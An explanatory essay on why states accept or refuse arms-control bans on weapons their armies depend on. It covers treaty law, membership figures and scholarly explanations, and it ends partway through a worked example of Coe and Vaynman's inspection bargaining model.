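# Why states accept or refuse arms-control treaties when they depend on the banned weapon

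## What a weapons ban asks of a state

Arms-control treaties are agreements in which states accept legal limits on the weapons they may make, hold or use. No state has to join one, and governments that face similar dangers often choose differently. On 1 May 2026, during a war on its own territory, Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 agreement that outlaws anti-personnel landmines. Over the preceding months, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left it. All five border Russia, and Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that they cited the increased military danger from it. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) recounts that Lebanese governments had shown interest in the treaty since the early 2000s but had similarly named the security situation as the obstacle to joining.

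Danger alone does not explain why some states join arms-control treaties and others leave them. Any explanation has to begin with what the treaty required of each state, because "joining" can refer to several distinct legal acts, and arms-control treaties involve quite different promises.

### A ban and its weaker relatives

A weapons ban is a treaty that forbids its members a whole class of weapon, usually at every stage from development to use. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Members of the treaty against them may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, or help anyone else to do so, according to a background paper by the treaty's secretariat (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). The 2017 nuclear ban treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*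 (2026), opens its list of prohibitions with the words "never under any circumstances". That phrase accounts for much of what a member gives up, because it includes war, when an army would want the weapon.

A ban also covers weapons the army already owns. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, though they can ask for more time (Arms Control Association, *The Ottawa Convention*, 2024). The cluster munitions treaty gives members eight years to destroy their stocks. As a result, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiled mines, more than 55 million in all, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and the 41 members of the cluster munitions treaty that declared stocks have destroyed them all. A government that later regrets joining has to buy or build the weapon again.

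A numerical limit requires much less of a state than a ban. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and left both with a full deterrent. It expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Virtual Briefing*, 2026). Military planners can adapt to a cap by choosing which weapons to keep. Cheating is also less of a threat under a cap, because a few dozen hidden warheads hardly matter to a rival that legally holds over a thousand, though they could matter enormously to a rival that has none.

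Rules on use limit what an army does with its weapons but let it keep them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited gas and bacteriological warfare, but a ban on possessing biological weapons came only in 1972 and one on chemical weapons in 1993. For landmines, stricter rules on use and a ban came within two years. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework of rules for particular weapons, tightened their protocol on mines. *Ending Civilian Suffering*, a legal history of disarmament treaties, reports that delegates to the convention's meetings often speak of "striking a balance between military and humanitarian considerations" (Docherty 2010). Campaigners and many states found the 1996 rules too weak, and by the following year they had a ban.

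A political declaration creates no legal duty. In September 2026, delegations from 91 countries met in Vientiane to review the cluster munitions treaty. They adopted a political declaration and a plan of 43 actions, and Timor-Leste signed a declaration of intent to join the treaty, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*. Timor-Leste may well follow through, but until it does, it has made no binding commitment (a promise whose breach has a legal consequence), and its army faces no new legal limits.

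Bans also differ in purpose. Docherty classes the biological and chemical treaties as "security disarmament", because states negotiated them mainly to remove a threat to one another, and the mine and cluster treaties as "humanitarian disarmament", because their main aim is to spare civilians. She acknowledges that the categories blur, but the difference affects who gains when a state joins. Much of the reward for giving up chemical weapons is that rivals give them up as well, so a state gains much less if a rival stays out. A country that clears its own fields of mines gets much of the benefit whatever its neighbours do.

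### From signature to obligation

Signing a treaty shows that a government intends to join, but it does not yet bind the state to the treaty's prohibitions. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, which can take years. The Marshall Islands signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997 and ratified it in March 2025, according to the UN treaty record *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*.

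Ratification is the formal consent that turns a signatory into a full member of a treaty, called a party. A government usually ratifies after a vote in parliament, by depositing a document with the treaty's official keeper, which for the landmine treaty is the UN Secretary-General. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius signed and ratified that treaty on the same day. Greece and Lithuania declared when they signed that they would ratify once certain conditions for carrying it out were met, which took Greece nearly six years and Lithuania four. Poland took fifteen years to ratify. In such cases, signing lets a government side with the majority while its army keeps the weapon.

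States that did not sign a treaty in time can join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. The Mine Ban Treaty was open for signature until it took effect on 1 March 1999 (Ukraine and Lithuania signed in the last week). States that had not signed by then have had to accede, as Finland did in 2012 and Lebanon did in 2026.

A treaty's duties begin when it enters into force. This first requires a minimum number of members, which is 40 for the landmine treaty and 50 for the nuclear ban, followed by a wait of 90 days, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Each state that joins later has its own waiting period. The United Nations' notice of Lebanon's accession, *Lebanon* (2026), quotes the rule for landmines, under which the treaty binds a new member from the first day of the sixth month after it deposits its accession document. For Lebanon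 that day was 1 November 2026, when its ten-year period for clearing mined land also began. Austria, Mauritius, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland all declared that they would apply the mine ban provisionally before it bound them, and Chile did so for the core prohibitions.

A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or alters a provision for itself. The Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations, so governments that have difficulty with a provision have filed "understandings" of what its words mean. Australia's, the most detailed, defines "use" as physically laying mines, which leaves Australian troops free to benefit incidentally from mines that someone else has laid, and "assist" as direct physical participation. Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic and Poland each declared that merely taking part in joint operations with a non-member's forces would not count as assistance.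 All of these countries are allies of the United States, which has never joined the treaty. A government cannot change the treaty by filing an understanding, but it can make public what it intends to keep doing.

Ukraine took a more drastic step in July 2025, when it announced that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. The Dutch government's treaty database page, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, lists the notice as a reservation. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and Ukraine still fully bound by the treaty.

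A count of a treaty's supporters can include states that are not bound by it. *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (Arms Control Association, November 2025) reported that 99 states, a majority of the world's countries, had signed, ratified or acceded to the nuclear ban. Only 74 of them were parties, and the other 25 had not accepted any of its prohibitions as law.

### The main treaties

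Six multilateral treaties cover the weapons governments have tried hardest to outlaw. The treaties differ widely in membership and in how anyone would detect a breach.

| Treaty | What it forbids | Opened / in force | Parties, late 2026 | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, for all members except five | 1968 / 1970 | 190, or 191 with North Korea | Yes, in members without nuclear weapons |
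| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological and toxin weapons | 1972 / 1975 | 189 (December 2025) | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons | 1993 / 1997 | 193 (2025) | Yes |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines | 1997 / 1999 | 162 | No standing inspectorate; annual reports |
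| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions | 2008 / 2010 | 112 | No; annual reports and requests for clarification |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons | 2017 / 2021 | 75 | Partly: checks on nuclear material, but no body yet named to verify disarmament |

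The UN's record for the landmine treaty shows 166 parties, but it still includes the five states that left and predates Lebanon's joining. Correcting for both gives 162, the number in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Universalization*. For biological weapons, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI gives 190 parties in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives 189 in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). The lower figure is probably right, because the UN's disarmament office counted 185 in *Universalization and joining the BWC*, and four more states joined in 2024 and 2025. The cluster munitions treaty has 112 parties, a number that Mines Action Canada repeated in September 2026, plus 12 signatories that are not parties. The nuclear ban has 75 parties and 26 other signatories, according to the Associated Press report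 in WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly fits the definition of a ban. It forbids nuclear weapons to most of its members but lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep theirs. The nuclear ban treaty forbids them to all its members.

Weapons bans provide for inspection less often than an outsider might expect. The chemical weapons treaty has a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. The nuclear ban treaty relies on the same agency, but its text does not name the authority that would verify that a nuclear-armed state had disarmed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the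 Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*.

The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. Members can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an inquiry. The Council has never used its power to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The mine and cluster munition treaties rely on members' own reports, and in 2025 only 60 per cent of the cluster munition treaty's members filed the required annual report. A government that gives up one of these three weapons has to depend largely on its own intelligence services to learn whether its rivals have done the same.

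### Five families of explanation

Perhaps surprisingly, many states accept such demands. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, notes that legally renouncing nuclear weapons has drawbacks for every state, since none can foresee its security decades ahead, yet most states have renounced them. He sorts scholarly explanations for why states join these treaties into five groups, which apply about as well to treaties on other weapons.

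The national security camp holds that a state joins a treaty when it expects to be safer inside it than outside. Greece and Turkey, rivals across the Aegean, filed their documents to join the Mine Ban Treaty on the same day in September 2003, so that neither would be bound before the other.

A second group emphasizes international pressure, which may be gentle. According to a United Nations document, the United States approached Chad, Comoros, Kiribati, Micronesia and Tuvalu about the Biological Weapons Convention in 2024. All but Chad had joined by the end of 2025.

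Scholars who stress global norms argue that governments join because the weapon has come to seem unacceptable. Norwegian People's Aid's *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion* interprets Lebanon's decision this way, as a choice to strengthen the norm against mines. This is a campaigner's view, though the organisation has worked on mine clearance in Lebanon for twenty years.

Other explanations are based on benefits that only members receive. VERTIC's *Universality of the BWC*, a page for states that have not joined the biological weapons treaty, lists the benefits of joining as training, stronger defences against natural outbreaks and a better chance of attracting biotechnology investment.

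The last explanation is domestic politics, which can push a state toward a treaty or away from it. The Finnish parliament, for example, voted 157 to 18 to leave the Mine Ban Treaty (Opanasenko, *Finland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*).

Most decisions mix these motives. The Finnish vote was an act of domestic politics, but the parliamentary committee that backed it cited the worsening security situation. Scholars from almost any of the five camps could cite Lebanon as support for their view. Mines and other explosive remnants killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024, and the state says it has never produced or exported mines. Even so, it took a cabinet decree in January 2026 to settle a question that had been open for two decades.

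Herzog stresses that several causes usually work together, and he thinks the existing research is not yet enough to decide between the rival theories. A single accession or withdrawal is not enough either. Testing the theories would require comparisons across many states, including some whose armies need the weapon far more than others do. Need alone will not explain everything, since 34 of the 50 states that once produced anti-personnel mines are now bound by the treaty against them.

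## Military dependence and how well it predicts refusal

The 16 past and present mine producers outside the Mine Ban Treaty may have stayed out because their armies need mines most. Testing this explanation requires a measure of need that doesn't depend on whether a state joined the treaty. Inferring need from that decision would make the explanation impossible to disprove.

Military dependence is the degree to which losing a weapon would weaken a state's defence plans, given the substitutes it could obtain. Analysts can assess it by asking whether the state holds the weapon, whether its war plans give the weapon a task, what a substitute would cost and how long the army would have to wait for it, and whether a likely enemy would keep the weapon.

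### Holding a weapon and needing it

The questions overlap with the findings of earlier studies on why some attempts to control weapons fail. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) summarises two of them. Sean Watts found that weapons tend to be hard to regulate when armies have widely deployed them and built them into their operations. Rebecca Crootof found the same of weapons that are the only way to achieve some military goal. Both regard a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Scharre and Lamberth add the enemy's behaviour, because they think fear of reprisal restrains armies at war far more than foreign disapproval does.

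The availability of a substitute probably matters most of the four, because a cheap replacement can make the other three irrelevant. The time needed to field the replacement also matters. An army that must destroy its mines within four years but needs seven to field a replacement would be weaker for three years, even if the replacement is excellent.

South Korea looks heavily dependent on mines. It has mined its side of the border with North Korea, which is also outside the treaty, to slow an invasion towards the capital about 50 kilometres away. Sensors, barriers and artillery could partly replace the minefields. How far they could do so is the hardest part of this dependence to judge, because it depends on how long a delay the army's planners think they need, and outsiders have little way of checking that. South Korea has never joined the treaty and gives the threat from the North as its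 reason.

Albania is an example of possession without dependence. In the early 2000s its officials found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in bunkers, left over from the communist period. There is no sign that Albanian war plans included it. Albania had already joined the chemical weapons treaty, so the find did not test its willingness to join, but it declared the stock when it could have concealed it. In 2007 it became the first country to finish destroying a declared chemical arsenal. Classifying states only by whether they held the weapon would put Albania and South Korea in the same category.

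South Korea is also widely reported to be the unnamed treaty member that finished destroying its chemical arsenal in 2008. North Korea never joined the chemical weapons treaty, and South Korea's defence ministry has said the North holds thousands of tonnes of chemical agent. South Korea therefore had both chemical weapons and landmines, and faced an enemy that kept both, but it gave up only the chemical weapons. The most likely reason is that these were easier to replace. South Korea could answer a gas attack with its own conventional forces and with US forces, including nuclear weapons, but a distant ally's arsenal cannot easily do the local job of a minefield.

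Relying on an ally's weapon can make a state more or less willing to join a treaty, depending on what the treaty forbids. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. This protection substitutes for a national bomb and so makes joining easier. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban treaty, because joining would mean renouncing that protection, among other things.

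### What predicts ratification

Case studies like these are easy to choose selectively, so the statistical work matters. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas 2023) studies ratification of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the mine ban treaty and the cluster munitions treaty. Earlier scholars mostly credited these treaties to campaigners and like-minded governments, who spread the idea that the weapons were unacceptable. Karlas accepts that this explains how the treaties came about, but argues that it cannot explain why some states joined and others did not, since all states heard the same message.

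He used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Applied to treaties, it tracks each state from the moment it could join and estimates which conditions make ratification more or less likely at any given time among the states that have not yet ratified. The method suits the problem because, unlike a simple count of members, it distinguishes a state that ratifies in the first month from one that ratifies after fifteen years.

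Karlas argues that democracies tend to ratify, that states tend to ratify when many others in their region have, and that an insecure environment prevents or delays ratification. He adds that these effects vary with how much each treaty reduces a state's security. If so, danger should deter a state more from a treaty that removes a weapon its army would use on the first day of a war than from one that mostly regulates how armies use their weapons.

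Karlas reports, however, that only 125 of the 197 states that could join the 1980 convention had done so, far fewer than had joined the mine ban, even though the convention is the oldest of the three treaties and in most respects the mildest. If states only compared what each treaty would take from their armies, the 1980 convention should have had the most members. Some governments that had no objection to its rules may never have got round to joining, which is different from refusing.

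Studies of other groups of treaties disagree about how external threats affect ratification. Karlas's *Multilateral arms control*, which analysed eight universal treaties and 205 states between 1963 and 2018, reports support for his argument that possessing the weapon and facing external threats both hold ratification back. His conference paper *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction*, which covers the five major treaties on these weapons over the same years, argues instead that an insecure environment speeds ratification up. *Explaining state participation in ten universal WMD treaties* (2023), which covers 1960 to 2022, concludes that security threats give only "a weak and incomplete explanation".

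Possession is a much more consistent predictor. In the analysis of ten treaties, states that had or sought weapons of mass destruction ratified later. Richer states, states that supported the Western-led international order and states whose regional neighbours had ratified were more likely to join. Karlas likewise predicts in a conference paper that states that have or seek the weapons will postpone ratification.

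*External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (Risse, 2022) offers a reason why danger gives such mixed results. Risse argues that a threat gives a state more reason to want weapons but also more to gain from a treaty that restricts its enemy, and these two effects may roughly cancel out. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a threatened state will oppose arms control because it wants more weapons. Colin Gray drew from this assumption the paradox that arms control is possible only between states that do not need it.

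To test this, Risse coded 1,178 arms-control resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted since the end of the Cold War, and scored states by how they voted. He counted a state as threatened if it had a serious military rivalry with another state that could realistically lead to war. Threatened states were neither more nor less supportive of arms control overall. Smaller states whose rival was a major power were less supportive, which Risse attributes to major powers' ability to shape agreements to exempt their own weapons. States fighting civil wars were more supportive of controls on conventional arms. Voting in the General Assembly demands far less of a government than destroying a stockpile, so these results measure attitudes better than they measure willingness to give up weapons. They still make it hard to argue that danger in itself leads states to refuse treaties.

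Research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty had seemed to give clearer results. According to Karlas's summary, several studies found that an alliance with the United States or the Soviet Union encouraged states to ratify, and some also found that involvement in militarised disputes discouraged them. The alliance finding is what one would expect if an ally's protection substituted for a state's own nuclear weapons. Karlas doubts that it applies to mines and cluster munitions, because a superpower's guarantee does not replace them in the same way. He also considers the number of disputes a poor measure of need, because a state may rely on a weapon against a serious threat without often fighting. For example, if minefields on South Korea's border help to deter an invasion, the better they work, the fewer clashes there will be to count.

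A more direct approach is to ask whether an army has recently used the weapon. Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues did this for landmines in countries with civil conflicts in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*. They began with a simple model of a government deciding whether to sign the mine ban. Let *w* be the military disadvantage of giving up mines, *r* the gain in reputation from signing first and *c* the expected cost of being caught using mines after signing. If the rebels will not sign anything themselves, a government gains from signing and complying only when *r* is greater than *w*, and from signing and cheating when *r* is greater than *c*. The more a government depends on mines, the larger *w* is, and a sufficiently dependent government will either refuse to sign or sign without intending to comply.

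The data broadly support the argument about dependence. In one model, the odds of signing for governments that had used mines or improvised explosives since 1997 were about a third of those for other governments. This estimate rests on only a handful of signings and passes a lenient statistical test, though the pattern is stronger in a model that combines the decisions of governments and rebels. The measure of use also counts bombs that a soldier sets off by remote control, which the treaty does not ban. In most versions of the analysis, democracies were not significantly more likely to sign. This differs from Karlas's argument, perhaps because the sample contains only countries with armed conflicts.

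The same researchers looked at rebel groups, which cannot join the treaty but can sign a parallel pledge run by the Swiss organisation Geneva Call. Groups that controlled territory were much less likely to sign, and groups with more troops were more likely to. Both results fit the idea of dependence unusually well, because mines are a cheap way to hold ground. Groups with territory to defend have a use for them, but those with many fighters can use troops instead.

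None of these studies fully measures dependence. Most record whether a state has the weapon or lives in danger, and very few try to measure the weapon's military task or whether a substitute could do it. That may not improve much, because governments keep war plans secret. Still, whether a state owns and uses the weapon is a better predictor of refusal than whether it has enemies, and what its neighbours have done also helps predict its choice. Lupu (2016), in *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?*, found that economic factors, especially trade, were the most consistent predictor of states' preferences across many kinds of treaties. This suggests that some of what looks like a decision about a weapon is a general habit of joining treaties or staying out of them.

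### Do states ban only weapons they no longer need?

A sceptic might conclude that if states that need a weapon stay out of the ban, then perhaps bans only ever cover weapons whose owners have lost interest in them. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, attributes this view to realists, who hold that states pursue security before anything else. *Evolution of treaties from conception to birth* takes a milder view, listing relatively obsolete weapons among the areas where arms-control treaties have succeeded.

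1. Governments put their own security first and will not give up a weapon that adds to it.
2. The members of weapons bans have given up the weapons in question.
3. The weapons therefore added nothing to the members' security.
4. The bans therefore changed very little, since armies would have dropped the weapons anyway.

It is reasonable to claim that governments put security first, but a government that does so may still give up a useful weapon if its rivals give it up too and it ends up safer overall. Whenever a treaty binds both sides of a rivalry, therefore, a government's decision to give up a weapon does not show that the weapon was useless.

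Many members had none of the banned weapons to give up. Gleditsch and colleagues cite the objection that most states joining the mine ban had no stocks of mines at the time. Some states that do want such weapons have opposed new rules from outside the treaties. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* describes a small number of states that keep, develop or use these weapons and have repeatedly vetoed or stalled progress. Both observations support the sceptic's case, because they suggest that few members of a widely joined treaty may have given up a weapon they valued.

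Landmines are still a difficult case for the sceptic. According to *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2011), the mine ban was the first ban on a weapon in widespread use, and Finland and some other members later decided they wanted mines back. *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Verdirame, Grant and colleagues, 2025), published by the British think tank Policy Exchange, has the subtitle "Can we still afford them?", which implies that the banned weapons are useful. The sceptic can reply that mines seemed useless in the quiet years after the Cold War and became useful again later. This is probably true of several European members, but it changes the sceptic's claim to one that governments misjudged what they would need or took a risk. A treaty that holds governments to such a judgement for 25 years has had some effect.

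### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are the most important test of whether dependence predicts refusal, because their owners gave up so much. Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared arsenals: the United States, Russia, India, South Korea, Albania, Libya, Iraq and Syria. Together they declared about 72,000 tonnes of agent, most of it Russian and American. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished destroying its declared stock, and the United States announced the same in 2023.

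The sceptic has some good evidence here. In 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical munitions, though it also paid for a new generation of them. In 1990 Washington and Moscow signed an agreement to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. By the questions set out above, these two largest holders of chemical weapons had an excellent substitute in their nuclear weapons, which could deter a chemical attack at least as well.

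Gas still has military value. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in protective gear, and soldiers in gas masks see less, breathe with difficulty and shoot less accurately. They argue that far more states would use gas in battle if military value were all that mattered. They think most states hold back because the advantage does not outweigh the added suffering and the fear of retaliation in kind.

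The exceptions fit that account. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, Scharre and Lamberth write, but never against powers that could retaliate, and Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrians who had no means of doing so. The value of a chemical weapon therefore depends a good deal on the enemy. Gas mostly slows both sides down when two well-equipped armies use it on each other, but it can be terribly effective against people without masks or gas of their own. An army that expects to fight its equals loses little by giving gas up if they do the same, while a government that expects to fight its own population may be less willing to give it up.

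Scharre and Lamberth's broader theory is that states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, meaning the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to political stability. They compare chemical and nuclear weapons to show that military value matters more. Chemical disarmament came first, even though nuclear weapons are plainly more horrible. The states that have nuclear weapons keep them because nothing else gives such a decisive advantage.

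A weapon's military value only partly predicts whether a ban will succeed. Scharre and Lamberth agree that most successful bans concern weapons that are not especially effective, but they think it too simple to conclude that no useful weapon can be banned. One of their examples is the ban on lasers that permanently blind people, which still allows armies to use "dazzlers" that blind an enemy temporarily and achieve much the same result in battle. By contrast, early twentieth-century rules on bombing and submarine warfare allowed the weapons in some circumstances and forbade them in others. Those rules collapsed in wartime because armed forces found that they could not fight effectively while following them.

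This theory is hard to use to explain past decisions because perceived horror and military value are both judgements, and a historian who already knows that a weapon was banned may be inclined to rate its value low. Substitutes are easier to check, since a researcher can look up whether an army had dazzlers, nuclear weapons or better artillery when its government decided. The evidence on lasers and chemical weapons fits the more modest claim that states give up weapons, including some that still work, when they can replace them at an acceptable cost.

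### Who decides what an army needs

To judge whether a weapon has substitutes, someone must first decide what it is for. Petrova argues that campaigners changed how governments made that judgement. She rejects the view that only useless weapons get banned, citing the campaigns against landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s.

Before those campaigns, she writes, military commanders and arms-control diplomats largely decided about such weapons among themselves. Campaigners brought the subject into public debate. They used what philosophers call immanent critique, which means judging an institution by standards it already claims to accept. Armies said they obeyed the laws of war, which require them to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. Campaigners accepted those rules and challenged armies to show that mines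 and cluster bombs met them. Armies that could once simply assert a need for these weapons now had to say how much they gained from them and compare that with the harm to farmers and children years later.

Weapons makers were responding to the same concern. Petrova cites American newspaper reports from 2003 about a "civilian friendly" cluster bomb and about efforts by the company Textron to reduce deaths from unexploded munitions. If such designs work, they make the older kind easier to give up, so public pressure can reduce dependence by creating demand for substitutes. Petrova also argues that the two treaties restrained American policy and weakened its legitimacy, although the United States joined neither.

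Her argument is a good reply to the sceptic's claim that bans change nothing, but a weaker reply to the claim that states decide whether to join by how much they need the weapon. Persuading an army that it has overestimated a weapon's value is easier when no enemy is near. Campaigners made the same case in South Korea as elsewhere, but the country has kept its minefields. Campaigners can probably persuade states where the weapon has some use and officers disagree about how much.

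### Willing members and the effect of a treaty

The dispute over useless weapons is one instance of a general difficulty in studying treaties, known as the selection problem, which *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (Lupu 2013) describes. Because states choose which treaties to join, a difference in behaviour between members and non-members does not show that the treaty caused it. Perfect compliance can mean only that the treaty demanded nothing its members were not already doing.

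*Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three kinds of government that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and joins gladly, since it gains access to civilian nuclear technology and gives up nothing. The second wants the bomb but joins under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then stop it from building one. The third joins under one set of leaders and regrets it under the next, when leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third. All three look the same in the data, and each has good reason to present itself as never having wanted the bomb.

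Researchers cannot run a proper experiment on the treaty's effect, because they can neither observe a world in which it never existed nor assign membership at random. The article reports that of 13 statistical studies of the treaty and nuclear proliferation, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

According to the article, the best attempt to get round the problem is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They used each state's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. In the matched sample, the chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. This large difference could still be misleading if governments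 hid their wish for a bomb so well that the matching missed it, although Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden factors would have to be very strong to reverse the result.

The evidence of an effect is weaker for landmines. Gleditsch and colleagues first found that governments that had signed the mine ban were significantly less likely to use mines. The effect lost its statistical significance when they accounted for the choices that led governments and rebels to sign. They describe it as having disappeared, but the estimate fell by only about 15 per cent, from 0.65 to 0.55 on the scale they used, while its margin of error nearly doubled. The data are therefore consistent with the treaty restraining governments about as much as the first estimate implied, or not at all.

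The theory of dependence predicts that dependent states will stay out of a treaty, so selection is part of the answer to who joins. But selection also makes dependence harder to measure. A government that expects to join may stop buying a weapon years beforehand, so that by the time it ratifies, it appears never to have needed the weapon. The American chemical arsenal was already marked for destruction when the treaty opened, so a study that began in 1993 would show that the United States had little to lose. Researchers who want to know what the country gave up would have to start with its war plans of the early 1980s, when its army in Germany was still training to fight under gas attack.

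## The security cost of joining and of being inspected

The security cost of joining a treaty can have three parts. The state loses the use of the banned weapon. A rival that cheats or stays outside the treaty may then hold a weapon that the state no longer has. If the treaty provides for inspections, inspectors may also learn about the state's defences unrelated to the banned weapon.

A government can often reduce the risk of cheating only by agreeing to stricter inspection, which also reveals more to the other side. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. American officials faced it in 1984, when they debated what inspections to propose for the future chemical weapons treaty. According to the paper's online appendix, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities.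 The intelligence agencies, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union could then enter sensitive American sites just by lodging a complaint.

Washington faced a similar choice over biological weapons in the 1990s. It had discovered an enormous secret Soviet programme and was unsure whether Russia had fully ended it, but it still passed up the chance to set up routine inspections, mainly to protect its own research on biological defence. This helps explain why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

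### Why fear of cheating is not a full explanation

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its economic output. Much of that money goes on matching rivals who are doing the same. Two rivals could in principle agree on the balance of power they would have reached anyway and save the money, but they seldom do. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, so they are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

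Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is the usual explanation for why states refuse arms-control treaties, but Coe and Vaynman think it is incomplete. A state that wants to prove it is not arming can let its rival inspect it. With enough access, the rival would notice any cheating at once and could respond, so neither side would have to trust the other. A full explanation must also cover why states refuse that access, including some that have little to hide.

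### The model

Coe and Vaynman answer this with a bargaining game between two states. One, the arming state, could build a new weapon, and the other, the monitor, wants to prevent this. The two states disagree about how to divide something, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in every period. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both sides can arm.

In each period, the monitor first chooses between offering a division of the prize and taking a costly action that ends the game, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the monitor makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to spend money on arming. An attempt to arm may fail, but a success immediately becomes public. The monitor may also find out about a failed attempt. Inspectors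 make this more likely, but what they learn may also help the monitor in a war or an arms race.

Without a deal, the arming state keeps inspectors out and tries to arm, and the monitor either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. The state keeps inspectors out because what they learn would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its intention to arm, which the monitor already knows. A government's secrecy is therefore poor evidence of what it is hiding.

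Under a deal, the arming state refrains from arming and the monitor gives it a larger share of the prize in return. If the monitor catches it cheating, the deal ends and both sides go back to what they would have had without one. In simplified notation, Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition under which such a deal can work without inspectors:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the condition works.

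| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: the value today of receiving 1 next period | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a period | 0.05 |
| k | Cost of one attempt | 0.05 |
| τ | Chance per period that the monitor detects a failed attempt | To be found |
| N | Value of conflict to the arming state once it is armed | 16 |
| P | Value to the arming state if the deal collapses | 6 |
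| Q | Value to the monitor if the deal collapses | 12.5 |
| S | Surplus from keeping the deal: 1/(1 − δ) − Q − P | 1.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total. Conflict would leave the two sides with 18.5 between them, so a deal saves 1.5. Without a deal, there would be conflict, because the monitor would do worse by letting its rival arm in peace. Arming would reduce the total to about 19.5, and the rival could expect about 7.3 of that even if the monitor offered it nothing. The monitor would be left with about 12.2, which is less than the 12.5 it gets from conflict.

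The right-hand side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. Success would raise the arming state's value from 6 to 16, but an attempt has only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, and the state must spend 0.05 to make it. The gain also arrives a period later, so it is discounted by a factor of 0.95. Cheating is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 − 0.05, or 0.425.

The left-hand side is the most the arming state can expect to lose by cheating. The monitor can promise it at most the whole surplus of 1.5, because the monitor would abandon the deal if it kept less than 12.5 for itself. The arming state loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, which everyone would notice, or if the attempt fails and the monitor finds out. Its expected loss is 0.95 × 1.5 × (0.05 + 0.95τ), which reaches 0.425 when τ is about 0.26.

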